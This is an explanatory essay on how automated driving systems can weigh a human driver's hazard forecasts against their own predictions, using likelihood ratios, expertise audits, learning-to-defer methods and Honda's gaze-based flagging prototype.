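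Experience may not protect a distracted driver. Crundall describes a 1999 experiment by McKenna and Farrand in which drivers had to produce random letters while responding to hazards. The extra task slowed the experienced drivers so much that they did no better than the novices. Crundall suspects that it interfered with judging and responding to the hazard more than with predicting it, but either kind of interference would delay a driver's warning. Some drivers also watch a hazard develop and never act.

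Drivers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In Crundall's second experiment, viewers rated their certainty from 1 to 5. As the blackout moved earlier, the average accuracy score fell from 88.1% to 56.9%, but average confidence fell only from 4.3 to 3.7. Confidence was also 3.7 for clips with no hazard. Novices were about as confident as experienced drivers despite being less accurate. A five-point rating isn't a probability, so it's uncertain exactly how overconfident the viewers were, but a system that relied on every confident driver would often be wrong.

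People can watch the same behaviour and disagree about what it means. *Investigating Contextual Variations in Explaining Plausible Narratives of Social Intention in Driving* (Oh, 2026), a bachelor's thesis that surveys other work, gives the example of a pedestrian lingering at the kerb, who might be waiting for a gap, distracted, or politely letting the car go first. The thesis doesn't measure how often observers disagree. Two drivers who disagree about whether the pedestrian is distracted or polite may both expect them to stay put, in which case the disagreement does no harm. It becomes a problem when one driver expects the pedestrian to wait and the other expects them to step into the road. Asking several drivers to forecast the same clips would show how often that happens.

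### Broken legs, real and imagined

Drivers are weaker than the machine in many ways, so there has to be a good reason to listen to them. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic reason in the 1950s. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but this one will keep him at home, so the friend should overrule the formula.

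For Honda's highway system, the ending lane was a broken leg, meaning a relevant fact that the system's model left out. It was an unusual one because merging lanes are common and engineers can add them to the map. Engineers can often build a broken leg into the machine once they can name it in advance, so the lasting reason to use human forecasts is that drivers can notice relevant facts nobody thought to include.

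The reply, which Meehl himself later supported, is that people see too many broken legs. They keep finding special reasons to overrule the formula, and most of those reasons turn out to be less reliable than the formula.

Overruling the machine on hunches can quickly cancel the benefit of informed corrections, as an invented example shows. Over 1,000 merges, the machine correctly forecasts whether the other vehicle will cut in 900 times. In ten of its 100 errors, the driver knows a decisive fact and corrects the forecast. The driver also overrules it on a hunch in 50 other merges, where the machine is right 90% of the time, as usual. This fixes five errors but spoils 45 correct forecasts. In total, the driver fixes 15 forecasts and spoils 45, leaving 870 correct. With the same ten informed corrections, more than 12 hunches would do more harm than good.

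For yes-or-no forecasts, overruling the machine raises accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the driver overrules it. But slowing unnecessarily usually does much less harm than hitting someone, so a designer may accept more false alarms than this rule allows.

The false alarm rate matters because most road users a driver passes are not about to do anything dangerous. The drivers in NightSteps caught about 86% of the crossings and raised false alarms for about 11% of the pedestrians who didn't cross. If they kept those rates on a street where only 10 of 1,000 pedestrians crossed, they would give about nine correct warnings and 107 false ones. The real number of false warnings would probably be lower, since Takken and You left out people walking along the pavement parallel to the car, whom a driver can easily dismiss. But most of a driver's warnings on an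 ordinary street could still be false, even if the driver seemed reliable on clips full of crossings.

### Testing whether the driver adds anything

A driver who usually forecasts less accurately than the machine may still have information that the machine lacks, so comparing overall accuracy can't settle whether to use the driver's forecasts. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a better test, grouping the cases that the machine cannot distinguish and then checking whether human judgement predicts the outcome within each group.

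In an invented example, a machine forecasts whether each of 200 trucks in merging lanes will cut in. It gives a probability of 0.20 to every truck holding steady in its lane and 0.60 to every truck drifting towards the line. It cannot distinguish between trucks within either group. A driver watches the same scenes and forecasts "cuts in" or "stays" for each truck.

| Truck's movement (100 of each) | Driver's forecast | Trucks | Cut in | Share that cut in |
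|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Cuts in | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Steady | Stays | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| Drifting | Cuts in | 70 | 42 | 60% |
| Drifting | Stays | 30 | 18 | 60% |

If the machine must give a yes-or-no forecast, it does best by predicting that every steady truck will stay and every drifting one will cut in. It is then right 140 times, compared with 134 for the driver. A designer who compared only overall accuracy would ignore the driver.

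Among the steady trucks, though, the risk is either 50% or 7%, depending on what the driver forecasts. Perhaps the driver can see which lanes are about to end. Among the drifting trucks, the driver's forecast makes no difference to the risk. The designer should use the driver's forecast only for steady trucks.

Alur and colleagues measure this with covariance, which is zero when two things have no linear relation. Let Y be 1 if the truck cuts in and 0 if it stays, and let Ŷ be the driver's forecast, coded the same way. For yes-or-no values,

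Cov(Y, Ŷ) = P(both are 1) − P(Y = 1) × P(Ŷ = 1)

This is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.09 for the steady trucks and 0.42 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 0 for the drifting trucks.

They use the same measure to define the groups. A group S counts as indistinguishable if, for every model f in a chosen class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where X is the information the models receive and α is a small tolerance. In words, no model of that type can use its inputs to predict the outcome any better within the group. Checking only the current predictor isn't enough, because another model might find a pattern in the same inputs, and then the better remedy would be to improve the predictor.

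Alur and colleagues prove that adding the human forecast through a simple linear fit within each group lowers the average squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus an allowance of 2α for imperfect grouping. For the steady trucks, this guarantees a reduction of 0.032. Replacing the machine's constant forecast of 0.20 with 0.50 when the driver says "cuts in" and 0.07 otherwise reduces the error from 0.160 to 0.121, a reduction of 0.039.

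A small sample can produce such a pattern by luck. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that needs only pairs of nearly identical cases. For each pair, the analyst flips a coin to decide whether to swap the two human forecasts, then recalculates the human's error across all pairs, and repeats the whole process many times. If the person was adding nothing, the swapped forecasts should be about as accurate as the real ones. If they are almost always less accurate, the person probably had information that the recorded inputs lack.

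One study applied this check to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the check gave strong evidence that the doctors were using relevant information the score didn't contain.

The grouping method produced a similar result with chest X-rays. On 500 images, three radiologists were about as good as eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. All eight algorithms classified 148 of the images as showing a collapsed lung. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in that group but also missed 16% of the real cases. In a car, the equivalent would be a driver who cancels unnecessary braking but sometimes also cancels braking that was needed, so acting on a driver's information can be dangerous even when the information is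 real.

A second experiment resembles the driver's situation more closely. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had solved it. The algorithm received only 33 features extracted from each photograph, much as a driving predictor may receive an object list instead of the video. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human judges. The human guesses still helped predict the outcome among photographs that the algorithm rated alike.

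The method assumes that future traffic cases resemble past ones, and the groups can be hard to find when the class of models is rich. The result also applies only to the class of models and the inputs that the team tested, so it may no longer hold once engineers add a map that shows where lanes end.

The method also assumes that a forecast doesn't change the outcome. If the ego vehicle slows because the driver expects a truck to cut in, the truck may move into the gap this opens. The forecast then looks correct even if the truck would otherwise have stayed in its lane. A team can avoid this by collecting forecasts on recorded drives, where the driver's answer can't affect what the truck did.

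## Deciding how much weight the driver's forecast gets

Even if a driver's forecasts contain information that the machine lacks, many of the driver's warnings may still be false. The system therefore needs a way to move its forecast towards the driver's without simply adopting it. For a yes-or-no warning, this requires knowing how often the driver warns when a hazard is coming and how often they warn when none is.

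### Combining the two forecasts

Suppose the machine gives the truck in the ending lane a 5% chance of cutting in, and the driver flags it. In past merges, the driver flagged 70% of the trucks that cut in and 10% of those that didn't. With these invented figures, 1,000 trucks that the machine forecasts at 5% would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | 35 | 15 | 50 |
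| Stays | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The driver flags 130 trucks, and 35 of them cut in, so the combined forecast for a flagged truck is 27%. Most flags are false, but a flagged truck is still more than five times as likely to cut in as the machine predicted.

The general rule uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

combined odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

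The machine's 5% forecast gives prior odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the driver gives the signal when the event is coming than when it is not, here 70% / 10% = 7. Multiplying the prior odds by 7 gives combined odds of 7 to 19, which is a probability of 7 / (7 + 19), or about 27%.

The driver's silence is also evidence, if the driver was watching. Of the 870 trucks that the driver doesn't flag, 15 (1.7%) cut in. But a driver reading a phone won't flag even a truck that is about to cut in, so a system that can't tell whether the driver is watching should leave its forecast at 5%.

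Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, give a version for more than two outcomes. The system multiplies its probability for each outcome by how often the person gives this particular answer when that outcome is the true one, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Take the earlier forecast for a car approaching a junction, and suppose the driver says "straight on":

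| Path | Machine's forecast | How often the driver says "straight on" in such cases | Product | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.12 |
| Goes straight on | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.280 | 0.76 |
| Stops at the line | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.12 |

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on labelling photographs. On one collection, people mislabelled 4.62% of the images and a neural network 6.10%, but the combination mislabelled 2.85%. On a harder collection of distorted photographs, people mislabelled 9.99%, the network 11.1% and the combination 6.62%. In both cases, adding the network's predictions to the people's labels reduced errors, even though the network was less accurate than the people.

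The rule uses the machine's probability as given, so the system has to calibrate it first, so that events forecast at 5% happen about 5% of the time. Kerrigan and colleagues include this step because neural networks tend to be overconfident. If trucks given a 5% chance of cutting in actually do so 15% of the time, the same flag should raise the forecast to 55%, not 27%. A team applying the rule to driving would also have to add up the probabilities of nearly identical versions of the same manoeuvre.

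### When a flag should slow the car

Whether the car should slow at a forecast of 27% depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose slowing counts as a loss of 1, whether or not the truck moves over, and a cut-in when the car hasn't slowed counts as a loss of 10. Keeping speed then has an expected loss of 10 times the probability of a cut-in, so the car should slow when that probability is above 10%. It should therefore slow at 27% but not at the machine's 5%.

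The driver's flag doesn't need to be very reliable to raise a 5% forecast to 10%. That takes a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1, which a driver would just about reach by flagging 70% of the trucks that cut in and a third of those that don't.

With a ratio of 7, a flag changes the decision when the machine's forecast is between about 1.6% and 10%. The combined forecast stays under the threshold if the machine's forecast is lower, and the car is already slowing if it is higher.

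A simpler design sets the probability to 100% whenever the driver flags a vehicle, as Wang and colleagues do in Honda's prototype. This amounts to assuming that the driver never gives a false alarm. When slowing is cheap, the assumption may do no harm, because the car slows at 27% just as it does at 100%. But suppose another car is following closely, and slowing costs 4 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 40%, so the car should keep its speed at 27%, but it would still slow at 100%. The total costs over the same 1,000 trucks are:

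| Policy | Slowing costs 1 | Slowing costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never slow | 500 | 500 |
| Slow for every flag | 280 | 670 |
| Slow for every truck | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Obeying every flag saves 220 compared with ignoring the driver in the first case, but costs 170 more in the second. The driver is equally good in both, so the driver's record alone isn't enough for a system to decide how to treat a flag.

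If the system sets a probability to 100%, it also can't revise it in light of later evidence, because no likelihood ratio can lower a probability of 100% or raise one of zero. At 27%, the system can bring its forecast back down if the truck brakes and drops behind.

### When a driver clears a hazard

A person can also tell the system that a hazard isn't real. The same formula applies, but the likelihood ratio is below 1, because people dismiss false hazards more often than real ones.

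Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, provide some figures from a simulator at Nagoya University, where people could tell an automated car that a pedestrian wasn't going to cross. With a touchscreen, the car drove past 48 of 53 pedestrians who were only standing there, but also past 4 of 53 who meant to cross. If driving past counts as clearing the pedestrian, the likelihood ratio is

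(4/53) / (48/53) = 0.083

Suppose the machine gives a pedestrian a 50% chance of crossing, which is prior odds of 1 to 1. If the driver clears the pedestrian, the odds fall to 0.083 to 1, a probability of about 8%.

That is a large drop, but not nearly enough to justify driving on. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a stop, the car should drive on only when the probability of a crossing is below 0.1%. At 8%, driving on is, on average, about 77 times as bad as stopping.

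To get from 50% to 0.1%, the system would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.001. Someone who cleared 90% of the standing pedestrians could then wrongly clear only about one crossing pedestrian in 1,100. To be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, a team would need a test with about 3,300 crossing pedestrians and no wrong clearances.

The ratio of 0.083 is rough, because four errors in 53 are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 18%. Even if the true error rate were 2%, the combined forecast would still be around 2%, or 20 times the threshold.

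The counts also record what the car did rather than what the person thought. Kuribayashi and colleagues counted a car as having kept going if its speed never fell to 1 km/h, so a car that slowed to a crawl counts the same as one that never braked. A person who judged the pedestrian correctly but fumbled the touchscreen could also appear to have judged wrongly. The ratio therefore describes the person and the interface together. That still has some use for a designer, because the car has to act on the input it receives, including mistakes. When people used a button on the steering wheel, the car passed 8 of 53 crossing pedestrians and 39 of 53 standing ones. That ratio of 0.21 would lower a 50% forecast of crossing only to 17%.

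According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

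Under the formula, the car would have been more cautious, even with a very good agent. Suppose the car's software estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of active buses and correctly for 98% of inactive ones. A "No" would lower the odds that the signals were active from 9 to 1 to about 0.18 to 1, which still leaves a 16% chance that children are getting on. The car should have stayed where it was and asked for a second opinion or waited for the bus to leave.

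### Adding caution and removing it

In the truck example, a ratio of 2.1 was enough to justify slowing. In the pedestrian example, only a ratio of 0.001 or lower would justify driving on, which is evidence nearly 500 times stronger. The gap exists mainly because a false clearance can kill someone, while a false warning loses a little time. The machine's starting forecast also matters. If it were already 1.2%, a clearance with the touchscreen's ratio would be enough to lower it to 0.1%.

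The asymmetry between warnings and clearances doesn't always hold. Braking hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind can be dangerous, so a warning that triggers it should need strong support.

Kuribayashi and colleagues nevertheless ask people only to remove caution. The machine treats every doubtful pedestrian as a danger, and the person picks out the harmless ones. They chose this design for the good reason that people are bad at continuous monitoring and at noticing what a machine has missed, so a system that relied on human warnings would often get none. If the person doesn't answer, the car stops, which is the safer mistake. But the design also gives the person the role in which a wrong answer does the most harm.

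Whether the car can act on a person's clearance therefore depends on what happens when the clearance is wrong. Kuribayashi and colleagues intend the car to keep its own short-range emergency braking, though they didn't build it for the experiment. Suppose that such braking prevents 99 of every 100 collisions, and that each hard stop counts as a loss of 5. The average loss from a wrong clearance then falls from 1,000 to about 15, and the threshold for driving on rises from 0.1% to 6.7%. The combined forecast of 8% would still be slightly too high, but a slightly better interface or brake would make the person's clearance usable. So a team that wants people to clear hazards may get further by improving the emergency braking than by looking for more reliable people.

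### When driver and machine react to the same cue

The examples so far assume that the driver's likelihood ratio is the same whatever the machine's forecast, but often it won't be. If the truck drifts towards the line, the machine raises its forecast, and the driver flags the truck for the same reason. Multiplying the machine's odds by the driver's usual ratio then counts the drift twice.

The invented example of 200 trucks, in which the driver's forecast helped only with the steady ones, shows how large the error can be. Over all 200, the driver said "cuts in" for 57 of the 80 trucks that did (71%) and 43 of the 120 that didn't (36%), a ratio of about 2 between the two rates.

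| Truck's movement | Machine's forecast | Using the overall ratio of 2 | Share that really cut in when flagged | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 33% | 50% | 4 |
| Drifting | 60% | 75% | 60% | 1 |

With the overall ratio, the system trusts the driver too much where both have seen the drift and too little where the driver has seen something new. The solution is to measure the ratio separately for cases with similar machine forecasts. In symbols, with m for the machine's forecast,

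likelihood ratio = P(flag | cut-in, m) / P(flag | no cut-in, m)

Kerrigan and colleagues start from this form and then drop the m, assuming that the person's label doesn't depend on the machine's once the true answer is fixed. They found only weak dependence in their two photograph collections, so the assumption caused little error there. It is riskier in traffic. In test drives of Honda's prototype, Wang and colleagues noticed that the driver sometimes flagged a cut-in that the system had already predicted, because the signs became clear to both within a few seconds of each other.

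People make the same mistake when they combine a machine's advice with their own knowledge. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call it correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A person treats the advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, the damage depends on the overlap, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. When the overlap is small, the advice improves the person's decisions even if they double count the shared evidence. When it is moderate, advice from a weak machine makes their decisions worse than no advice. When it is large, it is always better to let one of the two decide alone.

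These results are about a model and Amin and colleagues didn't test them on drivers, but they still bear on what a car should show the driver. If the display marks the truck as about to cut in and the driver then flags it, the flag may only repeat the display's forecast. The log should therefore record what was on the screen at the time, so that engineers can estimate separate ratios for independent flags and flags that followed a warning.

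Measuring the ratio this way takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 merges forecast at 5%, only about 50 trucks cut in. If the driver flags 35 of them, the rate at which the driver catches cut-ins could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, and the team needs a similar estimate for every other range of the machine's forecast. Kerrigan and colleagues needed as few as ten labelled examples, but they started from a sensible guess about human accuracy and used photographs in which every category was common. A driving team with little data should start with a ratio close to 1 and adjust it as evidence comes in.

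The team can use the coin-flip test of Alur and colleagues, pairing cases by the machine's forecast alone, to check whether the driver's answer adds anything to that forecast. If there is no sign that it does, the ratio should stay at 1.

Combining the driver's forecast with the machine's may not improve on either one. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how human and machine errors must be related for a combination to beat both, and finds that current models don't naturally meet these conditions on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err in different places from people had little effect. This result is less encouraging than the one for photographs, and forecasting is closer to what a driver does.

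### Training a model to choose who decides

Instead of combining two forecasts, a system can pick one. In learning to defer, engineers train a model, often called a router, to choose in each case between the machine's own prediction and an expert's. The expert may be a person or another model. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, write the cost of each choice as

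machine decides: (Y − h)²

expert decides: (Y − M)² + β

Here Y is the true outcome, h is the machine's prediction, M is the expert's answer and β is the penalty for asking. The router should choose the expert when the expert's answer would reduce the expected error by more than β. In a car, β could stand for the time and attention a question takes from the driver.

The standard method uses the expert's answer unchanged, even when its error is predictable and could be corrected. A driver might always expect trucks to move over two seconds sooner than they do. That forecast is poor as given, but adding two seconds could make it excellent. Montreuil and colleagues therefore train the system both to decide whether to ask for the expert's answer and to correct it. On four streams of test data, their method had lower total costs than seven others that used the answers as given.

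They also point out that the system underrates the expert early on, because it hasn't yet learned the right correction. If it then stops consulting the expert, it never collects the data that would reveal its mistake. A car that learned to ignore a driver after a few bad flags could get stuck in the same way.

Driving rarely supplies what these methods need:

- **The outcome of every case.** Montreuil and colleagues assume that the system learns the true outcome each time. If the car slows for the truck, nobody finds out whether keeping speed would have led to a dangerous cut-in.
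- **An outcome that the question doesn't affect.** They give the example of a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather. A car that slows while waiting for an answer can change what the truck or the pedestrian does.
- **The expert's answer for many cases.** DeSalvo and Mohri (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, point out that standard training asks every expert about every training example. Their cheaper method asks fewer, but it still needs the true outcomes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) allows some outside information to be missing during training, but not the outcome or the experts' basic predictions. Drivers comment on a handful of scenes and say nothing about the rest.
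- **A stable expert.** *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) addresses driving directly, with a method that learns when a particular person should have control. It assumes, for simplicity, that switching doesn't change how the person drives. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may not drive like one who has been watching for ten minutes. The experiments were simulations of obstacle avoidance.

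Collecting forecasts on recorded drives solves part of the problem, but the router is then trained on forecasts from people watching clips, who may be more alert than people sitting in an automated car.

A simpler router uses the person's answer whenever the machine's confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 952 questions, of which people got 49.9% right and the AI 68.9%. Routing by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%, while a perfect router, which always chose whichever was right, would have reached 77.8%. The AI's confidence averaged 0.65 on the questions that only the people got right and 0.77 on those that only the AI got right, but the two groups overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them. The questions weren't about traffic, but the same problem would arise if a predictor gave the truck in the ending lane a confident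 5%. The router would never use the driver's forecast, even though the driver could help in that case.

For most teams, measured likelihood ratios are a better starting point than a trained router. They need less data, and an engineer can see why a flag did or didn't change the forecast.

### Choosing between override, inform and neither

The formula covers what the system should do with a forecast it receives. The designer also has to decide when a driver should override the system instead. Drivers can't do these calculations while driving, so the designer has to do them beforehand and build the results into the controls, the display and the training.

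Whether the driver should inform the system or override it depends first on which part of the system is wrong. If it has missed the merge sign or misjudged the truck, informing it corrects the error and leaves the planner free to find a good response. If it has forecast the cut-in correctly and still isn't slowing, flagging the cut-in adds nothing, and the driver has to brake. The driver needs a display of the system's forecasts to tell a bad forecast from a bad plan.

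The next step is to compare the time left with the time each option takes. A flag has to reach the system, change the forecast and produce a new plan before the car begins to slow. A driver who is watching the road with a foot near the brake may be quicker, but one who was looking away first has to understand the scene. The figures in this example are invented. The combined forecast of a cut-in is 27%, and a cut-in that catches the car unprepared has a penalty of 10. Informing has a penalty of 1 because the car slows. Overriding has a penalty of 2 because a driver who is busy with the truck may also overlook a car alongside. With eight seconds left, 10% of cut-ins still catch the car unprepared after a flag and 5% after an override. With two seconds left, the figures are 80% and 20%.

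| Option | Expected cost, eight seconds left | Expected cost, two seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Inform | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Override | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Having the driver inform the car's forecast is best when there is time. With two seconds left, it is the worst choice, because slowing has drawbacks and usually brings no benefit. Overriding is then slightly better than doing nothing, but it would be worse than doing nothing if the driver were clumsier.

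*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) proposes that control should pass to the person only when their expected advantage outweighs the drawbacks of switching. The threshold also depends on how inclined the person is to override, so an alert operator steps in earlier than a tired or trusting one. This is a plausible description of what people do, but a weaker guide to what they should do, since a driver who is keen to take over may just have too many hunches.

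Finally, the decision depends on whether the response can be undone. A car can speed up again after slowing for nothing, but it can't take back a swerve into an occupied lane. Waiting is reasonable while a gentle response is still possible, because another second of watching the truck may settle the question. After that, waiting leaves fewer options for whoever has to act next. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) makes the same point about a machine that hands over to an expert. If engineers judge only the machine's part of the drive, a handover just before a crash can look fine, so they also have to count what happens afterwards. This penalises a machine that hands over a situation nobody could rescue.

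Put together, these considerations give the following rule:

| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| The system has missed a cue or misjudged a road user, there is time to replan, and a false alarm would cost little | Inform |
| The system has misjudged the scene, there is no time to replan, and the driver is watching | Override, by braking rather than swerving if braking is enough |
| The forecast is right but the car isn't responding properly, and the driver is watching | Override |
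| The system has already forecast the hazard and is responding to it | Neither |
| The car is stopping for something that the person thinks is harmless, and a mistake could injure someone | Neither, unless the person's record and the car's emergency braking together bring the risk below the threshold |

At Level 2, the driver's duty to supervise takes priority over the rule. A driver who sees someone in the road and doubts that the car will stop should brake at once, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary stop.

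## Letting the driver flag a hazard the machine has not forecast

A system won't prompt the driver about a cue it has missed, so the driver needs a way to offer a forecast unprompted. Honda Research Institute Europe developed one between 2020 and 2022. It started with a person playing the part of the car, then built working software, and finally ran a test with 15 drivers.

### A person playing the car

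Wang, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth (2020), in *Watch out!*, tested the idea in a driving simulator before building the software. They ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person does the machine's job. Participants looked at a vehicle they thought was dangerous and said "Watch out". An experimenter then slowed the simulated car or changed its lane, following a fixed protocol.

Participants found the function useful and could easily point out a vehicle by looking at it. Speech worked less well because it could be too slow when the car was quickly approaching the other vehicle. Participants also wanted to see what the car had forecast and what it planned to do. Being able to warn the car did not significantly change their trust in it.

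The comparison favoured the new function. As Wang and colleagues later acknowledged, the baseline car could not forecast at all, so almost any warning would have added something. The experimenter's protocol was also much simpler than a real planner, which may weigh a warning against other things and change nothing. *How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving* (2024), a review of 50 papers, marked the study "cannot tell" on whether its recruitment suited its aims. The study is reasonable evidence that people can point at a hazard with their eyes, but weak evidence that doing so improves a car that already makes forecasts.

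### From a flag to a new plan

In 2021, Wang and colleagues connected the driver's input to iTFA, the highway system in the truck example. iTFA tracks up to six nearby vehicles and detects overtaking patterns partly from the time to collision between a vehicle and the one ahead of it. A car 20 metres behind a truck and closing at 8 m/s would hit it in 2.5 seconds, so it will probably pull out. A sports car the same distance behind but closing at 1 m/s would take 20 seconds, which can fall outside the pattern even if its driver is waiting for a gap to overtake. A person may recognise this when iTFA doesn't.

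The driver's flag then works as follows:

1. The driver looks at the sports car and presses a button.
2. The software picks the vehicle closest to the driver's line of sight, plays a sound and turns that vehicle red on a screen behind the steering wheel.
3. It works out the direction of the lane change from the vehicle's position. A vehicle on the right will move left, and one on the left will move right, because the software assumes that drivers flag only vehicles that may enter their path.
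4. It raises the probability of that lane change to 100% and leaves the forecasts for other vehicles alone.
5. iTFA recalculates the probabilities of whole future scenes, and the planner chooses a new trajectory. If this involves changing lanes, the indicator comes on three seconds beforehand.
6. The flag lapses when the vehicle completes its lane change or stops being relevant, for example because the ego vehicle has overtaken it.

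Because iTFA plans by whole scenes, one flag can change the importance of several possibilities at once. Suppose it gives the sports car on the right a 5% chance of cutting in and another car, on the left, a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the scenes have these probabilities:

| Scene | Before the flag | After the driver flags the sports car |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts in | 85.5% | 0% |
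| Only the sports car cuts in | 4.5% | 90% |
| Only the other car cuts in | 9.5% | 0% |
| Both cut in | 0.5% | 10% |

The flag makes the planner prepare for the sports car. It also multiplies the planner's probability of a cut-in from both sides by 20, which might make the planner less likely to move left. A driver thinking only about the sports car could easily overlook this.

The rule for when a flag lapses could leave it active indefinitely. If the ego vehicle slows to make room and the sports car stays in its lane, the two could travel at the same speed for a long time, with the sports car never completing a lane change and the ego vehicle never overtaking it. A time limit or a cancel button would prevent this, as would a weight below 100% that falls as evidence against the cut-in builds up.

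The researchers tried the prototype in three simulated scenarios of their own. When a car closed quickly on a slow truck, iTFA predicted the cut-in and changed lanes without help. When the sports car followed a truck closely, the driver flagged it, and the ego vehicle was already moving over when the sports car pulled out. In the third scenario, a van was joining from an entrance lane. When the driver flagged it, the ego vehicle slowed smoothly because the lane to its left was occupied. Without a flag, the ego vehicle braked hard once the van moved over. The mechanism worked in these drives, but the drivers knew the system and what it was supposed to do.

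### Working out which vehicle the driver means

An eye tracker measures the direction of the driver's gaze, and the software has to match it to a vehicle. The simplest method is to extend the line of sight into the scene and select whatever it hits. But small errors in the angle grow with distance. If the tracker is wrong by 2 degrees, the line misses a point 100 metres away by

100 m × tan 2° ≈ 3.5 m

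That is about the width of a lane, so the line might miss the truck or land on a vehicle beside it. At 20 metres the same error is only 0.7 metres, so the line would still hit a car 1.8 metres wide if the driver was looking at its middle.

Choosing the vehicle nearest to the line in metres would favour vehicles close to the ego vehicle. Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing by distance:

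e(v) = sin α(v) = (distance from vehicle v to the line of sight) / (distance from the ego vehicle to v)

Here α(v) is the angle between the line of sight and the direction of vehicle v. The software selects the vehicle with the smallest e, which is the one at the smallest angle to the driver's gaze. In this example, the driver is looking at a distant truck, and the tracker is off by 2 degrees:

| Vehicle | Distance from ego vehicle | Angle to measured gaze | Distance to line of sight | e |
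|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 100 m | 2° | 3.5 m | 0.035 |
| Nearby car | 20 m | 6° | 2.1 m | 0.105 |

The car is nearer to the line in metres, but the truck has the smaller angle, so the formula correctly selects the truck.

The formula can't separate vehicles that appear almost in line with each other. When the sports car is 80 metres ahead and the truck in front of it is at 100 metres, both one lane to the right, they appear about 2.5 and 2.0 degrees from straight ahead of the ego vehicle. A gaze error of just over a quarter of a degree towards the truck would select the truck instead. At 30 and 60 metres, the error would have to be more than 1.6 degrees. Gaze selection is therefore least reliable for early flags, which are potentially the most useful.

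The 2021 version always selected a vehicle whenever one was in view, even if the driver was looking at a road sign. The 2022 version added a failure sound that played when no vehicle was within 30 degrees. This catches only large errors, because 30 degrees at 50 metres is 29 metres to the side. The red highlight on the screen shows which vehicle the software chose, but the driver has to look down to see it.

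The flag also has only one meaning, that the flagged vehicle will move into the ego vehicle's lane. In one of the 2022 scenarios, another driver swerved as if drunk, and a sensible warning would have been "keep away from this one". The software could only treat the warning as a lane change that was certain to happen, which might produce the right response for the wrong reason. A driver who expects a vehicle straight ahead to brake has no suitable flag.

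### What fifteen drivers did with it

In the 2022 study, Wang and colleagues replaced the button with a double tap on the steering wheel. Fifteen people, 13 of them men, completed three simulated highway sessions of about 12 minutes each. They could flag vehicles only in the middle session. The traffic behaved essentially the same way each time, but the researchers changed the vehicles' makes, types and colours to make the scenes harder to recognise.

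The sessions included cut-ins, close following, a merge from three lanes to two, a vehicle crossing two lanes before a fork, and the swerving driver. The researchers designed these scenarios to challenge iTFA, which is a sensible way to test whether a flag can help but doesn't show how often one would help on an ordinary drive.

Participants gave an average of 9.75 flags, about one per scenario, and 48.7% of flags changed what the car did. The main measure of driving was headway, the time the car would take to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead at its current speed. With flags, the average number of episodes with a headway below two seconds fell from 7.0 to 4.8, and the total time in them fell by a fifth. Wang and colleagues describe a headway just under two seconds as close but not dangerous, so these reductions are better evidence of a more comfortable ride than of fewer crashes. The average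 time before the car would draw level with a slower vehicle also improved.

Neither measure counts unnecessary braking or lane changes. A car that backed away from every vehicle in the next lane would probably do well on both. The paper describes no scenario designed to prompt false flags and doesn't report how many flags were wrong, so the improvement could come from good forecasts, extra caution or both.

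Memory may also have helped, because participants had already watched the same traffic once before they could flag vehicles. The vehicles were painted differently, but someone could still remember that the car behind the truck pulls out. The researchers combined the sessions before and after the flagging session to counteract learning, but that can't show how well people would flag hazards they were seeing for the first time. A better test would show each person new traffic in every session and vary which session includes flagging.

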